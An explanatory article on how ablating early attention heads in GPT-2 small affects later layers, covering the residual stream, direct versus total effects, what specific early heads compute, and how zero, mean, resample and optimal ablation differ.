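# Effects of removing early attention heads on later layers in GPT-2

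## How does GPT-2 work, and what does removing an attention head change?

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a stretch of text, a GPT-2 model computes a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. The model is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers often study these models by ablating a head, which means replacing its output so that its information is lost, and then recording what changes. Ablating a head in one of the first layers alters the inputs to the later layers, which do almost all of the model's computation.

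*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four models with the same design but different sizes. The parameter counts below include OpenAI's later corrections; the paper listed 117 million for the smallest model.

| Model | Layers | Width (numbers per token position) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 124 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million |
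| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion |

Most research on removed heads uses GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. Researchers number layers and heads from zero and write head 11 of layer 4 as L4H11. The early layers are layers 0 to 4 in GPT-2 small and roughly the first third of the layers in the larger GPT-2 models.

### From text to probabilities

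A forward pass is one run of the model on one text. It starts by splitting the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, and the model accepts up to 1,024 tokens at a time. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called the token embedding, and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The sum is the first value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position. Every later part of the model reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it.

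Nothing in the model overwrites the stream. Each head adds a vector to it, and so does each MLP, the part of a layer that transforms every position separately. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, therefore writes the stream that reaches a given layer at position $i$ as an exact sum:

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the sum runs over all components before that layer, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that component $c$ added at that position. Removing a head deletes or replaces one term of the sum.

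Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that what a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 11 can read directly what a head in layer 0 wrote. In GPT-2 small, 132 heads and 12 MLPs come after a layer-0 head. Removing that head can alter the input of all of them, but they may not all depend on it. Wang compared the directions in which each component writes with those from which later components read, for some 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small, and found strong links between heads many layers apart. Those scores come from the weights alone, so they show which connections are possible, but a particular text may use few of them.

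Before each attention layer and each MLP reads the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned weight and offset to each number. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division amounts to a fixed linear map plus a constant, which an analyst can fold into the neighbouring weights. The division matters more in an ablation experiment because its divisor, the LayerNorm scale, depends on the whole stream, so removing one head's output also rescales the contribution of every other component.

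After layer 11, the model applies a final LayerNorm and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If one token's logit rises by 1 and another's stays the same, the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

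### What a head does

A head's work has two parts, which an analyst can study separately: where it attends and what it copies.

At every position, the head computes a query vector and a key vector from the normalised stream. Each vector is 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by a constant, gives a score. A mask excludes all positions after $i$, and a softmax turns the remaining scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one and set how much position $i$ attends to each position $j$. These weights form the head's attention pattern.

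What the head copies depends on values and the output matrix. The head computes a value vector at each position, averages the values using the attention weights, and maps the average back to 768 numbers. Leaving out constant offsets, its output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ now stands for the normalised stream, $W_V$ is the value matrix and $W_O$ the output matrix. If the attention weights stay fixed, this output is a linear function of the normalised stream, a fact that some ablation methods exploit.

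Ablating L0H1 leaves the other eleven heads of layer 0 unchanged, because the heads in a layer run in parallel and the layer adds up their outputs. Heads in later layers can change in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition, after the query, key and value. If a later head builds its keys partly from the removed head's output, its attention scores change and it may attend to the wrong token, even if it is several layers later. If only its values depended on the removed head, it still attends to the same tokens but copies different information from them.

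### Attention first, then the MLP

In GPT-2 the two halves of a layer run in sequence. An excerpt of the model's code that thomwolf (2019) posted as *GPT-2 TensorFlow block class* shows the order: the program computes attention from the stream, adds the result to the stream, and only then computes the MLP from the updated stream. With LN for LayerNorm,

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x'))$$

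Removing a layer-0 head can first damage the MLP in the same layer. Each of the MLP's 3,072 neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, which includes one term from the embeddings and one from each of the twelve heads. The neuron then applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Suppose the embeddings and eleven of the heads together supply −1 to a neuron and the twelfth head supplies 3. The neuron's input is 2 and its activation is about 1.95. Without the twelfth head, the input is −1 and the activation is about −0.16, so the neuron is in effect switched off. Another neuron that received the same 3 on top of an input of 10 would stay strongly active without it. The damage therefore depends on what else is in the stream, and the removed head's output alone isn't enough to predict it.

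There is some evidence that this first MLP matters more than the others. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right one of two names. In early experiments, they knocked out each MLP in turn, and the model still did the task well unless the MLP was the one in the first layer. That result concerns the whole MLP, and a single layer-0 head supplies only part of its input. *First Attentions Last* (2025), a proposal for more efficient training, offers related evidence from outside GPT-2. Its design feeds the first layer's attention output into later MLPs, after analysis identified that output as the most important signal to keep.

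Other families use a different order. Pythia, a set of models from the research group EleutherAI that often appears beside GPT-2 in ablation studies, runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input:

$$x'' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

In Pythia, removing a layer-0 head cannot affect the layer-0 MLP, so the first components it can affect are in layer 1. A last-layer head in Pythia is followed only by the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, whereas in GPT-2 the last layer's MLP also comes after it. A result for "layer 0" or "the last layer" of one family therefore does not carry over directly to the other.

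### Direct, indirect and total effects

Because the final stream is a sum, an analyst can ask how much of a token's logit comes straight from one component. This is the component's direct effect. For component $c$ and token $t$ at the last position $i$,

$$\mathrm{DE}_c(t) = \frac{1}{S}\; u_t \cdot \Delta_c(i)$$

where $S$ is the final LayerNorm scale in the intact run and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, with LayerNorm's fixed parts folded in. The formula leaves out everything that later components do with $\Delta_c$.

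The total effect is the logit after the ablation minus the logit before it, with every later component recomputed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) places the direct and total effects in the standard framework of causal analysis and adds a third quantity, the indirect effect. To measure it, one keeps the component's own output at its normal value and gives the later components the values they take after the ablation. This isolates the part of the change that travels through other components. The direct and indirect effects need not add up exactly to the total, because LayerNorm and the MLPs are not linear. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) found that their sum came close to the total in a study of gender bias in several GPT-2 models.

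A toy sum shows how much the two can differ. Three components contribute to the logit of the correct token: an early head A, an MLP B and a late head C. The LayerNorm scale is held fixed. Head A writes a signal $s$, which is 1 in the intact run and 0 after ablation. A contributes $0.1s$ to the logit, B contributes $0.4 + 1.0s$ and C contributes $0.5 + 1.5s$.

| Contribution to the logit | Intact | A removed | Change |
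|---|---|---|---|
| Early head A | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| MLP B | 1.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Late head C | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 0.9 | −2.6 |

The direct effect of A is 0.1, so losing that alone would barely change the prediction. The total effect of removing A is −2.6, enough to cut the odds of the correct token against an unchanged rival by a factor of 13. Nearly all of the loss occurs in B and C, which were not directly altered.

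Early heads are prone to this because, as McGrath and colleagues note, a component can directly affect a prediction only if it writes at the position where the model makes that prediction. Anything written at an earlier position needs a later attention head to carry it forward. In Wang and colleagues' name task, L4H11, which they identified as a head that attends to the previous token, acts in the middle of the sentence. Its output there has a direct effect of exactly zero on the final word, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

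McGrath and colleagues measured the same gap in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. Over 1,209 factual prompts, ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. They replaced whole attention layers, so the result does not show how much a single early head matters. An early head also does not necessarily have a large influence. In the gender-bias study, the heads with the largest indirect effects were in the middle layers of each GPT-2 model.

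### Does early damage grow, fade or get offset?

In the toy sum, the damage from removing A grew on its way to the output because B and C depended on A's signal. If neither had depended on it, both would have kept their values and the logit would have fallen by just 0.1. The logit would also fall by 0.1 if B still depended on the signal but C changed in the opposite direction, contributing $3.0 - 1.0s$. Removing A would then lower B's contribution by 1.0 and raise C's by 1.0. The total effect is the same in these last two cases, but in the first the later components don't change, while in the second C offsets the loss at B. The question for GPT-2 is whether later components amplify the damage from removing an early head, leave it unchanged, or offset it, and how this varies with the head and the kind of text.

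Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, distinguish the cases by taking the change in the correct token's logit and subtracting the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. For a head that normally helps the correct token, a positive remainder means that later components made up part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair. A negative remainder means that later components do worse because of the ablation, which they call downstream breakage. In the first version of the toy, the remainder is −2.6 − (−0.1) = −2.5, so almost all of the drop in the logit is breakage. Rushing and Nanda set breakage aside to study repair, and the heads they found repaired were mostly in later layers. For early heads, breakage is at least as important. The remainder is a net figure, so it is zero in the last version of the toy, where breakage at B and compensation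 at C cancel.

These effects matter when researchers infer what a head does by removing it. Suppose a model stops completing sentences with the right name once a layer-0 head is removed. The head may have handled names, or it may equally have supplied something generic that the layer-0 MLP needs for every token. In the second case, the failure showed up on names only because the experiment tested names. McGrath and colleagues also caution against taking a small ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that when later components adjust, an ablation can both understate a component's importance and misattribute what it did.

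Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the common use of ablation to find circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a particular task. This search only has to sort components into important and unimportant. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large error in the measured effect seldom changes the sorting, though borderline components can be misclassified. This reasoning applies to whether a head belongs in a circuit, but not to what it computes there, which is usually harder to find out for an early head with a large total effect and hardly any direct effect.

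## What do the early heads of GPT-2 compute?

Early heads seldom affect the output directly, so researchers have worked out what they do from their attention patterns, their weights, and the later heads that use their output. The best-documented early heads in GPT-2 small find earlier copies of the current token, attend to the previous token, or link the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. A less familiar group records each token's position in the text, and some of the other heads seem to depend on this information.

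### Detecting repeated tokens

A duplicate-token head attends from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence. Wang and colleagues found two of them, L0H1 and L3H0, while tracing how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the second "John", both heads attend to the first. They do the same on sequences of random tokens, so the behaviour doesn't depend on names or grammar. L0H10 does this too, but it also attends to tokens in between, and on web text it detects only duplicates a short distance back.

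Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, tested all 144 heads on 100 sets of three sentences. One sentence in each set repeated a content word ("The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine"), one had no repeated content word, and one had a synonym in place of the second mention. Balogh measured selectivity as the average attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by the average attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. L0H1 scored 146, L0H5 74, L1H11 53 and L3H0 51, while no other head scored above 2.7.

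| Head | Selectivity, constructed sentences | Selectivity, WikiText-103 | Attention to a synonym, as a share of attention to a repeat | False positives with 5 distinct tokens | False positives with 180 distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 146 | 49.3 | 8% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| L0H5 | 74 | 53.8 | 1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| L1H11 | 53 | 22.6 | 29% | 62.7% | 100% |
| L3H0 | 51 | 15.4 | 25% | 100% | 100% |

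The WikiText-103 column comes from 761 passages of Wikipedia text with 35,998 repeated tokens. Selectivity is lower on this text, which Balogh attributes to words like "the" and "of" that recur constantly. Selectivity is still far above the average of 0.6 for comparison heads from the same layers, and L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 missed almost no repeats.

The false-positive columns come from a test of how the heads respond to a token that has not occurred before. Every sequence was 200 tokens long. It contained between 5 and 180 distinct tokens, then five new ones as probes, with padding to fill the rest. A probe counted as a false positive if it produced attention above 0.1 even though it had no earlier copy. Balogh compares the results with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses a stored item, but it wrongly reports new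 items as stored more and more often as it fills up. With $n$ items, $m$ bits and $k$ hash functions, its false-positive rate is about

$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

L1H11 fits this curve almost perfectly with $m \approx 5$ and $k \approx 0.86$, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because three of the five measurements are at 100%, leaving two informative points to set two parameters. L0H1 and L0H5 don't fit the curve at all. With 180 items, a classical filter with 64 bits, one for each number in a head's key vector, would be wrong more than 94% of the time, while these heads are wrong at most 4% of the time. A head keeps a separate key for every earlier token instead of filling a fixed-size store, so the analogy seems to explain little about these two heads.

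Balogh reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends broadly to all earlier text. It had seemed to match the formula best in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the sequences got longer as the number of distinct tokens rose. But when Balogh held the length constant, L3H0 gave 100% false positives even with five distinct tokens, as ordinary comparison heads did. Balogh adds that it ranks only 50th of 144 heads on a standard duplicate-token score.

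L3H0 may be a duplicate-token head even though the false-positive test shows that it attends to earlier text when there is no duplicate to find. A head can do that and still strongly prefer duplicates when there is one. L3H0's selectivity is 51, whereas a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier text would have a selectivity of about 1. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a survey that splits each head's output into separate features, identified L3H0 as a duplicate-token head from eight of its ten features. *Talking Heads* (2024) also treats it as one, and describes how its output feeds the values of a later head, L7H9.

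Balogh also tested how similar a second word must be to an earlier one for these heads to respond. Balogh put each of 100 target words in a sentence, followed by a second word chosen by its cosine similarity to the target in GPT-2's embedding space. For the target "chapter", the sentence was "The chapter was noted and the … was confirmed", and the second word at a similarity of 0.9 was "sections". Across all targets, at a similarity of 0.9, L0H5's attention fell to 17% of its level for an exact repeat, L0H1's to 44% and L1H11's to 50%. At 0.5, L0H5 no longer responded, while L1H11 still gave false positives for 17% of words. L0H5 therefore detects near-exact repeats, and L1H11 also responds to related words. Balogh counted three similar heads in GPT-2 medium and 27 in GPT-2 large, 22 of them in early layers.

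### What a duplicate-token head writes

These tests measure where the heads attend, not what they write to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues proposed that duplicate-token heads write the position of the earlier copy. A short calculation shows how a layer-0 head could do this.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found from the weights that L0H1 gives its highest scores to pairs of identical tokens. The current token always matches itself, and on web text L0H1 mostly attends to its own position. If the same token also appears once earlier, L0H1 should split its attention about equally between the two positions. Balogh reports that L0H1's attention to the first occurrence is 0.478, which fits an equal split.

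Suppose then that a token with embedding $e$ occurs at positions $j$ and $i$, that $p_j$ and $p_i$ are the position embeddings, and that the LayerNorm scale $\sigma$ is the same at both. With equal attention to the two copies, the head's output at $i$ is

$$h_i \approx \frac{1}{\sigma} W_O W_V \left(e + \frac{p_i + p_j}{2}\right)$$

Without the earlier copy it would be $\frac{1}{\sigma} W_O W_V (e + p_i)$. The difference between the two is

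$$\frac{1}{2\sigma} W_O W_V (p_j - p_i)$$

The token's identity cancels out, and the repeat's contribution depends only on the two positions. Wang and colleagues' experiments support this. They replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences where the position information differed. This reduced the preference for the right name by at least 88% as much as altering the later heads that use this information. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. Adding text before the names without changing the distance between the two mentions made no real difference, so the later heads seem to use relative position.

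### Attending to the previous token

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and records its identity at the current position. In "A B", for example, it records at B that A came before. Induction heads in later layers use this information to continue repeated text. Wang and colleagues found L4H11 and L2H2 by looking for heads that influence the keys of induction heads. On 100 random tokens repeated once, these two had the highest average attention to the preceding position of all 144 heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* also labels L4H11 a previous-token head, based on all its features, and in Wang's map of the weights L4H11 has the strongest link to the keys of every induction head.

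Previous-token heads vary in how strongly they attend to the previous token. In 69 of the 144 heads, average attention is higher one position back than at any other distance, but only 11 pass Balogh's stricter test for previous-token heads. L2H2 and L3H3 give the previous token about twice as much attention as everything else combined, and L4H11 attends almost entirely to it.

L4H11 doesn't seem to find the previous token by using the position embeddings to match, for example, a query at position 57 with the key at position 56. Averaging the position embeddings in groups of ten gives ten neighbouring tokens the same vector, yet L4H11's attention pattern barely changes. The model's predictions also hardly change, and only begin to break down with groups of 50 or 100.

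The mask that stops each position from attending to later ones also provides information about token order. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far gives the first token a weight of 1/10 at the tenth token and 1/11 at the eleventh. Its output therefore changes gradually through the text even where the position embeddings are identical, and a later head can use this change to tell which of two tokens comes later. In this simple version the signal fades quickly, with the weight changing by only 0.000004 between tokens 500 and 501. Real heads would need a stronger signal that far into a text.

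L2H2 and L3H3 turn rough information about token order into previous-token attention in two steps. Their attention scores are higher for more recent tokens, but lower for any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself. Suppose the scores for five tokens would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the match lowers the current token's score from 5 to 2. The previous token now has the highest score, and the softmax gives it 59% of the attention. This method should fail when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the previous token's score is lowered too, and previous-token attention does become less reliable in that case.

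L4H11's attention scores peak at the previous position. To do that, it must rely on information that earlier heads have written, probably L2H2, L3H3 and several similar ones. Blurring the position information in the residual stream across groups of ten positions just before layer 2 badly disrupts L2H2, but doing the same just before layer 4 has little effect on L4H11. Another test blocks every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 but leaves the position embeddings intact. L4H11 then no longer locates the previous token at those positions.

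Neither test proves that evenly attending heads supply the signal. The blocking also disables L2H2 and L3H3 at the affected tokens, which would be enough to explain the result. Most of the evidence is attention patterns on individual prompts, without averages over many texts.

There is better evidence that some early heads write position information of their own. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) studied L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7. When the same token appears in different contexts, position accounts for 90–99% of the variation in what these heads write. L1H10 attends widely over the earlier text and L1H2 mostly to nearby tokens. The other three attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text. They always copy the same value from it, but their attention to it changes smoothly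 with position, so their output does too.

Most of this output lies in directions of the stream that the position embeddings hardly use. When Adler and colleagues removed the position part of the five heads' output but left the original position embeddings in place, the model's loss rose by 0.0117 nats, about ten times as much as when they removed a random part of the same size. Attention changed most in layer 2, where L2H2 is. Wang's map likewise shows heads in layers 1 and 2 reading the position embeddings and most later heads reading little from them. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) found that L8H11, a much later head, also gets little of its position information from the embeddings, and that attention to the start marker matters more.

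However, the heads that attend to the start marker can't fully explain how L4H11 works. How much they attend to it depends on the position embedding in the query, so averaging those embeddings should blur their output as well. These heads may supply a token's approximate place in the text, while the mask supplies the exact order of neighbours.

Another experiment is relevant to removing L4H11. In a prompt where "turtle" had followed "ninja", the model gave "turtle" a probability of 99% after the next "ninja". Redirecting L4H11's attention so that it recorded "ninja" as the token before "pirate" hardly changed the prediction, presumably because the other previous-token heads still carried the correct information. Doubling the redirected head's output as well raised the probability of "pirate" to 65%.

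### Joining the pieces of a word

GPT-2's tokenizer splits many words, so that "Libertarian" may reach the model as "Liber" and "tarian". To use the word's meaning, the model has to bring the pieces together, a step that researchers call detokenization. Kamoda and colleagues studied how attention in layer 0 contributes to it, using the weights alone. Since layer 0 reads only the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, they could split each attention score exactly into six terms:

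$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $p_i$ are the token and position embeddings at position $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the LayerNorm scale, $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $b$ comes from the head's query bias. The term $e_i^\top M e_j$ depends only on the two tokens the head compares, while $p_i^\top M p_j$ and $b^\top p_j$ depend only on position.

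Kamoda and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary by its token-comparison term with a given second piece. For L0H7, when the current token is "iens", "sap" ranks first and "Al" second, which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". With "yo", "Tok" ranks first, and with "Korea", the top-ranked tokens are forms of "North" and "South". The term therefore links parts of names as well as parts of words.

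Each head was scored on how well this term separates pairs that are common in web text from pairs that are not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. L0H7 scored 0.88, L0H11 0.81, L0H6 0.79, L0H1 0.40 and L0H5 0.29. This fits Balogh's results well, since heads that match a token with its own copies should be poor at matching it with its usual neighbours.

Two tokens that belong together must also be next to each other, and the position terms help select for this. The term $b^\top p_j$ rises almost steadily towards recent tokens, while $p_i^\top M p_j$ oscillates but is also high nearby. Their sum, after the softmax, concentrates attention on the closest tokens. On real web text, L0H7's attention at position 500 closely follows this prediction, but L0H1's does not because its preference for identical tokens outweighs the position terms. This agrees with the averaging experiment, where L0H7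 and L0H4 were the heads in layers 0 and 1 whose attention visibly depended on exact position embeddings.

Of the remaining terms, only $b^\top e_j$ has much influence. It favours certain tokens regardless of the current token, and in L0H7 these tend to be rare (the correlation with token frequency is −0.68). Rare fragments are probably more useful to attend to than common tokens such as "the".

Kamoda and colleagues explain only part of detokenization. They show how a word's last piece comes to attend to the piece before it, and the head can then copy information about that earlier piece forward. The MLPs probably combine the two into one meaning, since earlier studies of other models found MLP neurons that respond to whole compound words. The analysis covers only layer 0 and doesn't explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

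### One head, several jobs

L0H1 is among the early heads with the strongest evidence for a single function, but it does more than detect duplicates. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its six most important features all respond to the word "of". Kamoda and colleagues found that it also gives a high score to "Barack" when the current token is "Obama".

The reason may be that L0H1 attends to the current token when there is no earlier copy. It would then write a transformed version of that token's embedding at nearly every position. This fits the results of Adler and colleagues, who predicted each head's average output for each type of token from its average attention and average values. L0H1 had the smallest error of all 144 heads, 0.001 against a median of 0.272. Averaging hides what the head does in particular contexts, but the small error suggests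 that much of L0H1's output depends only on which token is present. Removing L0H1 would therefore remove generic information about each token as well as the signal for repeats. Balogh's ablations did affect sentences without repeated words.

Labels also depend on the inputs researchers choose. On random tokens, L0H7 gives the previous token about 19% of its attention, which would make it a weak previous-token head. But adjacent random tokens rarely form words, so this test misses most of what L0H7 does on real text. L3H0 lost one of its labels when Balogh changed the method for building sequences of different lengths. The feature survey covers more varied text, but Adler and colleagues treat its labels as only indicative.

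Most of this evidence also concerns attention, which shows where a head's information comes from. What the head writes is less certain. Wang and colleagues did not have time to run two checks on the duplicate-token heads. The first was whether the query and key weights match identical tokens, which Kamoda and colleagues have since confirmed for L0H1. The second was whether the value and output weights copy position embeddings.

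## What should replace a removed head's output?

After a researcher removes a head, the residual stream still holds 768 numbers at every position, and every later component still uses them as input. The researcher therefore has to choose what to add in place of the head's usual output. That choice affects the size of the measured damage and how to interpret it.

The replacement also has to happen before GPT-2 applies the layer's output matrix. The model places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side, 64 numbers each, and multiplies all 768 by this matrix. Afterwards every number mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so zeroing a block of 64 no longer removes a single head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a block after the multiplication, and compared it with the correct version on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small,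 using the task of continuing a repeated list of four words. The two versions' results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The methods below replace the head's output $h(x)$ on an input $x$ with another vector.

| Method | Replacement for $h(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens when the head's whole contribution is missing? |
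| Mean | $\mu = \mathbb{E}[h(X)]$, the average over a dataset | How much depends on what the head writes about this input in particular? |
| Resample | $h(X')$, where $X'$ is another input drawn at random | What happens when the head's output belongs to the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual | $h(x^*)$, where $x^*$ is an edited copy of $x$ | How much depends on the detail that the edit changed? |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage | How well can the rest of the model do without information from the head? |

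Zero ablation is the oldest of these methods for attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, traces it to a 2019 study in which Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model, one at a time. Most of these removals made little difference to accuracy. Researchers later turned to mean ablation to avoid giving the model vectors that never occur in normal use.

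For mean ablation, a researcher runs the intact model on many texts and averages the head's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, used 20,000 samples and took a separate average at each token position. Position matters a great deal for heads such as L1H10, whose output depends mostly on where a token is. Separate averages keep this position information, while a single average over all positions removes it. Both methods are valid, but only the single average tests whether later layers need that information.

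Position-specific averages can also leak information. If only one prompt in the dataset has a twentieth token, the average at position 20 is the head's output on that prompt. Li and Janson therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also left the head's output at the start marker unchanged, because it is the same for every text and many heads attend there when nothing else in the text stands out.

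For resample ablation, Rushing and Nanda ran the model on an unrelated text, saved the head's output, and inserted it while running the model on the original text. The method's main advantage is that each inserted vector is one the head really produces. But the vector may still conflict with the rest of the residual stream. If L4H11's output indicates that the previous token was "ninja" while the other previous-token heads indicate "pirate", later layers receive a combination that no real text would produce.

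Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of information and "spoofing" for the harm from misleading information. Suppose a model must choose between two equally likely answers and depends entirely on one head. Without the head's information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Replacing the head's output with its output on an input that has the other answer removes the same information, but the model may then give the wrong answer a probability of 100%, which makes the loss infinite.

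### Separating a constant offset from information

A head's output is its mean plus its variation around that mean, $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

Suppose a head writes just two numbers: (4, 1) if the current token has occurred before and (4, −1) if it hasn't, with both cases equally common. The 4 is a constant offset and says nothing about the input. Neuron P in the next MLP reads the first number, to which the rest of the stream adds −3. Neuron Q reads only the second number. With the GELU function, their activations are:

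| | Head's output | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, repeated token | (4, 1) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Intact, new token | (4, −1) | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean ablation | (4, 0) | 0.84 | 0.00 |

Both ablations stop Q from distinguishing repeated tokens from new ones. Zero ablation also switches off P, which carried no information about repeats. If another task depends on P, that task will fail too, and the removed head will seem to have contributed to it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that an ablation can break MLP neurons by shifting their effective bias, even if the head had no meaningful role.

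Every head in GPT-2 has at least a small offset of this kind. The value vectors include a learned constant, and because the attention weights sum to one, that constant passes through the weighted average unchanged.

Mean ablation of L0H1 still removes two signals: a transformed copy of the current token, which the head writes at nearly every position, and a signal for repeated tokens. To remove only the repeat signal, one could replace L0H1's output with its average for the current token, or with its output on an edited text in which the earlier copy is a different word.

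### Why the choice matters more for an early head

A replacement vector in layer 11 goes to one MLP and the output. In layer 0, it goes to all the later heads and MLPs and passes through 24 LayerNorm steps. Each of these components can produce an unnatural output from an unnatural input, and later components receive that output. Changing an early head's offset may therefore switch neurons on or off and redirect attention throughout the model, whereas changing a late head's mostly shifts the logits by a fixed amount.

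Huang's results look like this kind of general damage. Under zero ablation, the most important heads for continuing the repeated list were L0H0, L0H7, L1H3, L11H0 and L0H10. Four of these five are in the first two layers, and L4H11, the clearest previous-token head, isn't one of the five. Ablating the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats per head. But ablating them also affected an unrelated arithmetic task, and the difference between the tasks wasn't reliably larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$, and $p = 0.274$ in a larger rerun). GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic questions right, so that task is a weak comparison. Huang did not repeat the experiment with mean ablation, which would have shown how much of the effect came from missing offsets.

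There is less direct evidence that unnatural inputs are worse when they arise early. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, shifted hidden states in other models towards their values on corrupted text. Small shifts changed the output almost in proportion to their size, but large ones often did not. This departure grew with depth, which seems to count against the argument. However, they shifted the states only at the position of the prediction, and early heads do much of their work at other positions.

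### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation looks for the constant that leaves the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\left[ D\big(M(X),\, M_a(X)\big) \right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(X)$ is its prediction when the head's output is $a$, and $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They adjust the 64 numbers that feed into the output matrix, so the result is always an output the head could produce.

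Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the head's output is replaced with the constant $a$, and let $a^*$ be the constant that minimizes $g$. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than $a^*$, because the expected loss of a randomly drawn replacement is an average of $g$ over the values drawn, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove the same information as replacing the output with $a^*$, so any loss beyond $g(a^*)$ must come from the choice of replacement vector.

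The mean would be the best constant, at least for squared error, if everything after the head were linear. In the example above, neuron Q has an average activation of 0.34, but mean ablation gives it an input of 0 and an activation of 0. An input of about 0.5 would restore its average activation. Nearly all of the model's nonlinear computation happens after an early head, so the mean may be a poor choice for such a head.

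Li and Janson compared the methods on every head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using the name task described earlier:

| Replacement | Average damage (KL divergence) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |

For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as replacing it with the mean and 11% as much as replacing it with zero. By this measure, most of the damage found with the usual methods comes from the replacement value. The figures cover components in all layers, so they don't show whether this extra damage is larger for early heads.

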